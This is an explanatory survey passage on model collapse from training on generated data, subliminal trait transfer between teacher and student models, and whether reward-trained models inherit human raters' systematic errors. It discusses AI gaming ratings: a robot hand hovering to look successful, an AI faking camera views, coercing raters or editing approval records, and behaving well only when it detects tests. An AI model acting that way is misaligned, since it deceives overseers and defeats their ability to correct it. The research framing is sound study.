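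Neth considers switching to a new proxy whenever the old one begins to fail. One version provably reaches the best outcome, but it requires measuring how much each feature matters, and people use proxies because they can't measure that. He more modestly suggests stopping optimisation when outcomes start to get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. For a language model, that means checking its outputs during training against something other than the reward, such as new human judgements or questions with known answers.

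## Errors passed on through model-generated training data

Developers often train one model on the output of another. Some do this deliberately, because generated data is cheap or because they want a small model to imitate a large one. Others do it unknowingly, because the web pages they collect contain text written by chatbots. In both cases, the first model's output stands in for the data distribution, so training also fits the second model to the first model's errors.

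In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated this over many rounds. They called the resulting decline *model collapse*. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round's training data also included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

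They trace collapse to three sources of error. *Statistical approximation error* comes from finite samples and disappears with unlimited data. *Functional expressivity error* comes from misspecification, where the model cannot represent the true distribution. On its own, it enters only at the first model. In the two-peak example, the first model fits N(0, 10) to the two peaks, and the second fits N(0, 10) to data that already follow N(0, 10), so it adds no further error of this kind. *Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure or the choice of loss, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

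The language experiment can't separate these sources. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Each dataset was therefore probably less varied than the model's own distribution.

### How sampling noise acquires a direction

Finite samples are enough to cause collapse, even if every model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose an item has probability 0.001 and each dataset contains 1,000 samples. The chance that the item is missing from a dataset is

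$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

If an item is missing from the training sample, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, so it can't appear in any later dataset. If the item instead appears twice by chance when one appearance was expected, its probability doubles, but it can still vanish in a later round.

After ten rounds of sampling, the item is gone in about 84% of chains. In the remaining 16%, its probability averages 6.3 times its original value, so the average over all chains is still exactly 0.001. The error in the item's probability is therefore random across data draws, but the error in the number of distinct items is systematic, because an item that disappears can't return. Eventually each chain produces only one item, and Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of ending on a given item equals its original probability.

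Real language models give every token some probability, so a lost phrase could in principle reappear. But LeBrun and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate the probability of rare sequences, which makes the phrase less likely to reappear.

A bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples narrows in a similar way. With $n$ samples per round, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is on average $1-1/n$ times the variance of the curve that produced the samples. With 100 samples per round, the average variance after 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$ times the original, or about 37% of it.

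Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias, and the average variance over many chains then stays constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance of a chain still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply, so a 10% rise and a 10% fall leave 99% of the original variance. With 100 samples per round, a typical chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds and less than 0.01% after 1,000. The average stays constant because a few chains have enormous variances.

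This takes many rounds for large datasets. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $n$ for the bell curve, and to a word's original count for word frequencies. A word that occurs 1,000 times in the original data has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of disappearing within 100 rounds, while a word that occurs once has about a 98% chance.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation in *Position* to argue that people could train trillions of models before total collapse became noticeable. But rare facts can disappear much sooner, because a fact that appears once in the data has a 37% chance of being absent from the next dataset of the same size, however large the dataset is.

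### Keeping the original data

In these calculations, each round's data replace everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each round's output to a growing pool that still contains the original data. For linear regression with $d$ inputs, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $T$ examples per round, the expected test errors after $n$ rounds are

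$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if each round replaces the data, but only 1.63 times if the data accumulate. This is because the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the pool when it arrives, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error as it would if the batch were used alone.

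Experiments with small networks gave mostly the same result. Language models trained on children's stories got worse when generated stories replaced the originals, but not when generated stories accumulated alongside them. The growing amount of data only partly explained this, because models trained on datasets that grew to the same size but contained only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. For variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

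The bound also covers only random error, because each regression in this model is right on average. Suppose each batch of generated data is also shifted by a fixed amount $b$, perhaps because the sampler favours certain outputs. With accumulation, the total shift is

$$b\left(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right),$$

which is $1.9b$ after 10 rounds and $4.2b$ after 100, and has no upper limit. With replacement it would be $9b$ and $99b$. Keeping the original data therefore stops random errors from building up indefinitely, but only slows a systematic one.

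*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the regression result to maximum likelihood. It proves that, under standard assumptions, maximum likelihood avoids collapse when generated data accumulates alongside the real data, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. It also constructs cases that violate those assumptions, where maximum likelihood would work on real data but collapses arbitrarily quickly on generated data.

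### Which setting is realistic

Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and his colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic because nobody deletes the existing data on the internet after training a model. They found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, which explains some of the disagreement. In a 2023 version of the Wikipedia experiment, for example, the models' perplexity on real text (a measure of how poorly they predict it) rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the term means any loss of performance, but not if it means error growing without limit.

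*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard. It shows that, in a regression setting, larger training sets can stop improving performance when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. A systematic error behaves this way because a fixed share of data from the wrong distribution moves the best fit by an amount that doesn't depend on the sample size. The result is compatible with a bounded error, since an error can stop shrinking without growing.

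Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger argument on total failure, which developers can avoid by keeping their existing data. But they agree that future models will lose some rare data, and say that nobody knows how much. Fresh human data may also depend more on earlier models than the accumulation argument assumes. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses recommendation systems whose users increasingly follow the system's suggestions. New records of users' choices then partly reflect the old model, and in the paper's theoretical analysis, less popular items can disappear first.

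Recent results suggest that the kind and source of synthetic data matter as much as the amount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds that one round of training on natural text mixed with model-rephrased text did not reduce performance, but that textbook-style text generated from scratch often did, even when mixed with plenty of natural text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that train on one another's output, a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if all of that data comes from stable sources. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a small diffusion experiment in which the distribution remained stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh.

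### Replayed random numbers

Some fast collapses in experiments may come from a software setting. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a popular program for running language models. At each step, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every text gets the same random numbers at the same position, so a token with a small number gets picked in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts makes the token more probable. If the next round uses the same seed, the token gets the same small number again and is picked even more often.

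Liu and Han separated the two conditions by varying how they set the seeds. For one model with 1.6 billion parameters, they measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three rounds.

| Seeds | Shared by all texts in a round | Repeated every round | Unique sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | Yes | Yes | 15.2% |
| New shared seed each round | Yes | No | 95.5% |
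| Fixed seed for each text | No | Yes | 99.8% |
| Different seed every time | No | No | 99.9% |

The tokens favored by chance differ from seed to seed, but repeating one seed favors the same tokens across texts and rounds, which makes the error systematic. Training then incorporates the error into the model's parameters. When Liu and Han generated new texts from the collapsed model with separate seeds, much of the variety returned, but 46% of the texts still opened with the phrase that had become dominant.

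Separate seeds did not prevent every kind of decline. Five of the eight models Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, as the theory predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three rounds, even though their wording stayed varied. Liu and Han also found signs of the shared-seed problem in data released from one published study of model collapse. Shared seeds can't explain the jackrabbit text, because it was generated with beam search, which doesn't draw random numbers.

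### Traits copied from a teacher

Rare items disappear under repeated sampling regardless of the first model. Even a single round of training can also pass on a particular bias from the model that generated the data. *Distillation* trains a *student* model to imitate a *teacher*. If the teacher puts glasses in 30% of its portraits instead of 10%, the student will learn to do the same. Training on more generated portraits better preserves rare items, but it also makes the student match the teacher's bias more precisely.

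A developer might hope to block a known bias by removing everything related to it from the generated data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that this can fail, and named the effect *subliminal learning*. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

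1. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal or person.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. They removed badly formatted answers, including any with words in them, and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned a student on these numbers, starting from the same base model but without the instruction, and asked for its favourite.

A control student was trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. In the most striking case, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher instructed to love Trump. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish the numbers of a teacher instructed to love pandas from ordinary ones.

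The effect was weaker when the teacher generated chess moves, and one of the three base models, Ministral 8B, showed almost none. When the teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, the student named that animal less often than the control did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

Some of this variation may come from chance in how the data was generated. Van der Weijden and colleagues averaged over five training seeds but used the same 10,000 examples each time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the seed used to generate the data matters much more than the training seed. A result that holds across all five students could therefore still be due to chance in the one dataset they shared.

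### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about small changes to a model's parameters. Suppose the student starts at $\phi_0$ and the teacher is at $\phi_0+\Delta$. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The component of this change in the teacher's direction has the sign of

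$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^\top J\Delta)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

Imitating the teacher on any prompts, even ones about numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher along $\Delta$. The argument doesn't establish how much the step affects answers about animals, so a particular trait may still fail to transfer. The argument also doesn't apply if the student has a different base model, because the same $\Delta$ would then have a different effect.

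Experiments with different base models mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. The largest rise in six attempts was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and in four of the six the preference fell. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and training on its answers raised a Qwen student's counting accuracy by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. The accuracy of a Nemotron student, which has a different base, went from 9.8% to 9.5%. There is at least one exception. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary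 language instead of numbers.

The effect also depends on how developers fine-tune the student. Most of the open-model experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a setting called rank. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. When the teacher favored wolves, wolves appeared in 1.0% of the student's answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% for the base model. Removing the standard system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, reduced the rank 32 figure to 12.9%.

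The argument about small parameter changes doesn't explain why training all the parameters would remove the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the teacher's instruction shifts its internal activations in a certain direction and the student learns a similar shift. When adding the teacher's direction to a model's activations didn't induce a trait, the trait didn't transfer through training either. This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that, at ranks below 64, a single direction in the add-on's parameters recovered most of the effect. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, and developers who train all the parameters may face less risk from it.

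When a trait does pass from teacher to student, it can persist in later generations. Vo and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained ten generations of students in sequence, each a fresh copy of the base model trained on numbers from the model before it. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These rates come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because most of the teacher's output passed the filter. Without the system prompt, the tenth generation didn't mention owls at all, although its internal activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. A developer who checked only the model's answers without the system prompt would have missed the inherited trait.

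A teacher model can pass a trait to a student without writing any of the text the student trains on. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a model with a hidden trait served as a judge and influenced training only by ranking the student's own answers. The student acquired the trait in 17 of 48 experimental settings, including some in which the answers consisted only of numbers.

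## Whether models inherit the systematic errors of human raters

Reward models learn from people, and people make mistakes of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, built an argument on this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI much smarter than humans will kill everyone. Item 20 of the list makes four claims:

1. Human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
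2. Whatever predicts their ratings best will predict those errors too.
3. A system that maximises ratings will favour the cases that raters wrongly rate highly.
4. A system that learned the ratings perfectly and maximised them perfectly would kill the raters.

In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training on a loss function doesn't produce a system that keeps pursuing that loss in new environments, so item 20 describes what would go wrong even if it did.

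### Regular errors in human ratings

Besides preferring long answers, raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). People also misjudge their own experiences. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue with Eli Tyre about item 20, the alignment researcher John Wentworth recalls a day at a theme park when queues took up 95% of his time but make up only about 30% of his memory of it. A reader adds that most people would say there is no limit to how much should be spent on saving one child with leukaemia, an answer that surveying more people would not correct.

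*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors by checking whether raters agreed with themselves. In a dataset of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset about harm, another rater gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Among pairs of requests the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

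Erratic ratings like these vary largely at random from one occasion to the next, so averaging would remove much of the error. But Ghafouri and colleagues also found a systematic difference in the harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half.

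They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. In a simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared the majority verdict with that of draws from the whole pool. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably combines the two comparisons.

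The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance within random sets of that rater's ratings. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that range from harmless to dangerous. Someone who rates a question about self-harm statistics low and a request for methods high looks inconsistent by this measure, while someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 looks consistent. The 13-point gap is therefore good evidence that the two groups differ systematically, but not that the permissive group is wrong.

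Some of the disagreement may reflect different values rather than error. For example, Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings and that more educated people gave lower ones. Developers would struggle to screen out inconsistent raters in advance, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

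Yudkowsky's claim that raters err in regular ways is nonetheless well supported. The better evidence comes from cases where ratings can be checked against an independent standard, such as when raters accept a false statement because it sounds confident.

### Predicting the rater or the thing rated

Suppose the rating of an output $x$ is its true value $v(x)$, plus an error $e(x)$ that raters regularly make on such outputs, plus random noise that averages to zero. The predictor with the lowest squared error is the conditional mean,

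$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rating}\mid x]=v(x)+e(x).$$

The best predictor of human ratings reproduces the raters' systematic errors, but training may not produce that predictor, or anything close to it on unfamiliar outputs.

In the 2015 essay *Two Kinds of Generalization*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, described two ways a system could learn to label videos. It could predict which label a person would give, or it could model what is in the video, much as a person's brain does. On ordinary videos, both methods give the same answers. But if a video shows only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", a system that predicts people's labels may answer "apple", because some people would take the money. Christiano suggested that searching for the shortest program would tend to find a system that predicts people, while searching for a small circuit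 would tend to find one that models the video.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, turned this contrast into a research problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. The builders train an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want its answers to be based on the system's own information about the vault, but it might instead become a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

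The training data can't easily rule out the human simulator. Where the labellers are right, both kinds of reporter give the same answer. If the photograph also fooled the labellers, the human simulator fits their labels better, and more data of the same kind would then favour the wrong reporter even more.

### Label noise and the most common label

Experiments with bad labels suggest that networks can ignore many errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers after adding randomly labelled copies of the training images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network still classified 91% of new images correctly after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. Some of the random labels were right by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels gave the correct digit, while each of the nine wrong digits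 had about 10.

Random labels are an easy case, so Rolnick and colleagues also concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, accuracy was close to what it had been with random errors, as long as the correct digit was at least slightly more common than any other label.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, cited these results against item 20 in an online discussion. Turner argued that labelling many ones as sevens is a regular, easily described error, so if item 20 were right, accuracy should fall noticeably as the mislabelling increases, but in the experiment it hardly fell.

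Wentworth replied that the researchers had always kept the correct digit at least as common as any other label. When the most common wrong digit was equally common, accuracy dropped to around 50%, about what random guessing between the two would give. If the wrong digit had been more common, accuracy should have fallen to almost zero. On Wentworth's reading, item 20 is about cases where most raters are wrong, and the experiment includes none.

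Accuracy can also hide an error the network has learned. Suppose 20% of the ones in the training set are labeled "seven". A well-trained network will give a one about an 80% probability of being a one and a 20% probability of being a seven. Accuracy depends only on the most probable label, so the network scores perfectly on ones. But a program that sampled labels from these probabilities would label about 20% of ones "seven".

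This explanation is incomplete. When Rolnick and colleagues added random labels to ImageNet, accuracy fell steadily even though the correct label remained by far the most common. The fall was probably due to too little data. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy required about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Noise can therefore reduce accuracy on a small dataset even when the correct label is still the most common.

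Chatbots usually choose their words by random sampling, so a model trained to imitate flawed examples can reproduce errors that appear in only a minority of them. Lowering the sampling temperature makes these errors less frequent. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%.

Tuning with a reward goes much further in the same direction, suppressing errors that a minority of raters make and greatly amplifying errors that a majority make. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.05. If 20% of raters prefer the worse answer, the tilted distribution almost never produces it. If 62% prefer it, as in the earlier example of raters who favour length, the odds in its favour become about 22,000 to 1.

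### Strong students and weak supervisors

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a closer analogy to people supervising a more capable AI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small model label examples, trained a larger model on those labels, and tested the larger one against correct answers. In the summary of the main result given by *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level supervisor. The student therefore did not simply copy its supervisor's mistakes.

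Turner took this as further evidence against item 20. Wentworth estimated from the paper's graphs how many mistakes the student had copied. On language tasks, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time. The student disagreed with it in about 10% of the cases where it was right, and agreed with it in about 70% of the cases where it was wrong. The student's error rate was then roughly

$$0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.7=0.34.$$

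Wentworth attributed 28 of these 34 percentage points to the student learning the supervisor's errors. By this estimate, inherited errors were already the main limit on the student's performance.

Another participant objected that the calculation assumes a student trained on correct labels would get all of those cases right. Some questions are hard for both models, so they would share some errors whatever the labels. If a student trained on correct labels had an error rate of 20%, for example, the weak labels would account for only 14 points in total. The calculation therefore requires the performance of such a student as well as the agreement figures.

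Turner also noted that larger students agreed less often with the supervisor's errors, which counts against the idea that more capable models always copy more mistakes. However, a contributor to the same discussion pointed to an appendix of the paper, where the strong model heavily copied the weak model's errors when they were easy to predict. This result is the most relevant to item 20, because Yudkowsky's claim is about errors that are regular and easy to describe. A large model can probably learn a preference for long answers much more easily than the scattered mistakes of a small network.

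Later theory has tried to explain when a student improves on its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a common form of the result:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}}\le\text{Error}_{\text{teacher}}-(\text{Misfit}-\epsilon)$$

The *misfit* is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder. A student that copies every label has zero misfit, so the inequality guarantees no improvement. Disagreeing with the teacher doesn't guarantee improvement either, because the remainder can be as large as the misfit. Analyses of this kind often assume that the student can represent the correct answers.

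Other explanations concern what stops the student from copying the teacher's errors. One theory described in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) predicts an improvement when the strong student can't fit the weak teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* lists three proposed causes: a student with greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty or constraint that discourages close fits), and stopping training before the student fully absorbs the errors. The paper also studies a student with the same capacity as its teacher, trained to convergence on new inputs that the teacher labelled.

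Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the idea of filtering exact for a simple class of models. Their student learns the closest match to the supervisor's labels among the functions it can represent. If the supervisor's error is $e$, the student's expected squared error is

$$A+\|Pe\|^2.$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels, and $Pe$ is the part of $e$ that the student can represent. The student inherits that part in full and filters out the rest. One of their examples compares two situations that differ only in whether the student can represent the direction in which the supervisors err most. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 6 if it can represent that direction and 3 if it can't.

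This formula partly supports both sides. A student can improve on its supervisor without ever seeing a correct label, as Turner said. But if the student is flexible enough to represent every function, $Pe$ equals $e$ and the student filters out none of the error. Large language models can represent a rule such as "raters prefer long answers", so if they avoid this error, it must be for another reason, such as training stopping early or pretraining having made the correct answer easier to learn.

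One contributor to the discussion of Turner's argument expects that if training is stopped at well-chosen points, performance on most tasks will level off, but not decline, as student models get larger. This prediction depends on how fast models learn the task relative to the errors, and the contributor acknowledges that on some tasks they might learn the errors too quickly for it to hold.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that a base model trained on systematically biased weak labels doesn't converge to the correct function. Mixing those labels with another biased source doesn't generally help. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers that rely on misleading features, such as a demographic trait that happens to accompany the correct label. It proposes retraining the student on the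 examples the student is most confident about. This should help if the student is more confident where the teacher was right, but a student can also be confident about an error it has learned well.

### Slightly wrong and very wrong ratings

A model that inherits its raters' errors isn't necessarily dangerous. In the dialogue, Tyre asks why a reward model that is a little off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth agrees that it wouldn't be, as long as its errors are small *everywhere*.

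A short calculation shows why. Suppose the rating $r(x)$ is always within $\delta$ of the true value $v(x)$. Let $\hat x$ be the output with the highest rating and $x^*$ the output with the highest true value. Then

$$v(\hat x)\;\ge\;r(\hat x)-\delta\;\ge\;r(x^*)-\delta\;\ge\;v(x^*)-2\delta.$$

If ratings on a 100-point scale are never wrong by more than 3 points, the highest-rated output is at most 6 points worse than the best one, however many outputs the system searches. This limit holds even if the errors are systematic and the system exploits all of them.

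Wentworth worries that human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" in many situations. The bound then gives no protection, because one badly overrated option is enough to defeat it. Ratings are likely to be worst where a capable AI can influence what the raters see. If raters judge the state of the world from a few photographs, the AI could arrange what appears in them and do anything to the rest of the world. It could also force the raters to press the approval button, or alter the database that records their approval.

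Tyre doubts that only very large errors matter, and gives the example of a personal goal to read more pages per day, which led to choosing lighter books and brought little of the intended benefit. Easy books are an ordinary choice, so a proxy can be far off even among ordinary options. Wentworth thinks mild optimisation for human ratings would have a similar effect, leaving people apparently well off but not very satisfied.

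Tyre mainly objects that training should discourage the extreme schemes. Raters would strongly disapprove of an AI that locked people into machines, so an AI trained on their judgements should learn not to do it. It might also learn simple values, such as not hurting people, long before it could understand how the rating process works. With enough varied examples of happy people, any remaining vagueness in its idea of happiness might not matter much.

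Wentworth accepts that an AI would probably learn a concept of happiness similar to the human one, but doubts that it would pursue that concept. Whenever making humans happy and getting high ratings require different actions in training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward. A sufficiently capable AI could also tell a simulated test from the real world. In a test, it would learn to leave the simulated raters alone, because seizing them would earn a bad rating from the real ones. Outside the test, the same motive would give it a reason to seize the real raters.

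After this exchange, Tyre sees a dilemma in how far an AI generalises from its training. If it generalises too little, it may learn not to stab people with one kind of knife but still be willing to use another. If it generalises too much, it may use every example to infer how the rating process works and pursue only high ratings. Safety would require a level of generalisation between these, such as learning a general rule against violating people's bodies. Tyre also suggests that GPT-4 may be closer to a collection of overlapping habits than to a planner with a single aim. Wentworth agrees that how much an AI relies on explicit planning depends partly on how it becomes powerful.

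Wentworth and Tyre largely agree on what item 20 establishes. Wentworth says the item doesn't rule out that training an AI on labelled examples of happiness simply works, because it concerns only systems that optimise hard for ratings. Tyre finds the argument plausible but expects real systems to develop in surprising ways.

Yudkowsky's claim that optimisation finds raters' errors needs much weaker assumptions than his claim about death. The image model described earlier didn't need to understand how its judge worked to satisfy it by writing a number into a picture. It found the judge's mistake by trial and error, and training reinforced the behaviour that exploited it. Taking control of the raters requires an AI that can plan around its own training and has the means to act on the plan. Rating errors alone don't show that training will produce such a system.

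### Pretraining and the KL penalty

In a fictional dialogue by Zack Davis, a character named Simplicia argues the optimistic case against a pessimist named Doomimir. Simplicia points out that language models get most of their abilities from pretraining on human text, and that developers then make only limited changes using a reward and a KL penalty. Simplicia expects such a model to flatter its raters somewhat, but not to bribe or threaten them.

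In an early experiment, people rated clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to succeed. Simplicia notes that this system learned everything from the reward, whereas a language model starts with broad knowledge of how people do things.

Wentworth, writing as Doomimir in the discussion that followed, replies that this knowledge makes raters easier to exploit, because internet text contains plenty of information about what impresses people and what they fail to check. Doomimir also argues that the KL penalty doesn't forbid threats and promises, since they are common in that text, but concedes that they would be poor tactics for present chatbots because raters know that a chatbot can't hurt or pay them.

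The formula for the tilted distribution shows how much protection the penalty gives. If the base model gives a certain kind of answer with probability $q$, and all other answers receive equal rewards, raising it to a probability of one half takes an extra reward of

$$\lambda\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, an answer that the base model gives 20% of the time needs an extra reward of 0.07, while one that it gives once in a million times needs 0.69. The penalty therefore does little to prevent common faults such as flattery, but it is more effective against rare behaviour unless the rating error is large.

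Simplicia also cites the Reddit summaries, which human raters liked less when the penalty was too weak. Some of the over-optimised summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Developers could see this failure and correct it, and Simplicia hopes they can keep doing so as models improve. Doomimir objects that the researchers measured quality with human ratings, which can't reveal the raters' own errors. If raters believe a common falsehood, a model that repeats it will do well in both training and evaluation. The same applies to invented citations that nobody checks, and to advice whose bad consequences appear many years later.

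Both arguments have some force. Developers can find and fix failures that raters recognise, and such failures have been common. To find and fix failures that raters don't recognise, developers need a standard better than the ratings used in training. The experiment by Burns and colleagues was useful because it had such a standard, since its supervisor was weak enough that the researchers knew the correct answers.

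### Subtracting the raters' errors

Even regular rater errors are hard to model and subtract, because developers observe only the raters' choices, which reflect both the quality of the answers and the raters' bias. In the earlier example, raters prefer the longer of two answers with log-odds of +0.5. Either the longer answer is worse, with true log-odds of −0.5, and the raters add 1 for length, or it is better by 0.5 and the raters have no bias. Their choices fit both accounts equally well.

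Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person's behaviour as the output of a *planner*, which turns a reward function into actions. A planner may be perfectly rational or have any kind of bias. Someone who knew all of a person's behaviour, in every possible situation, would still face many pairs of planner and reward that produce exactly that behaviour:

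- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do precisely what they do.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the behaviour.

A preference for simplicity can't be relied on to find the true account of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The true account divides that behaviour correctly into values and biases, which generally takes additional information. An inference needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, and no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

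Despite this result, people constantly learn about each other's values with the help of shared assumptions, such as that someone who regrets a choice probably made a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that equivalent requests deserve equal ratings. If someone rates two equivalent requests 100 and 0, at least one rating must be wrong, but the assumption doesn't show which. It also can't be used to detect errors that a rater makes consistently. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers meant "emotionally supportive", will pass every consistency test.

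*RLTHF* (2025) tried a more practical correction, reversing the human labels that didn't match a model's predictions. These were 25% of the labels in one preference dataset and 20% in the Reddit dataset. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals, which suggests that many of the original labels were mistakes. But if the model has learned a regular bias from the raters, its predictions will match the labels that contain that bias, and it may flag labels without it. The method should therefore work much better on scattered errors than on errors the raters share.

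Comparing several raters has a similar limit. Li and Cai write each supervisor's label as the correct answer $f$ plus an error $e_j$. Adding any function $h$ to the correct answer and subtracting it from every error leaves all the labels unchanged:

$$f+e_j=(f+h)+(e_j-h).$$

Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but not the error they share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each supervisor gives the same labels, yet training a student on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error in one situation and increases it in the other. Without correct labels, any method for telling the two situations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

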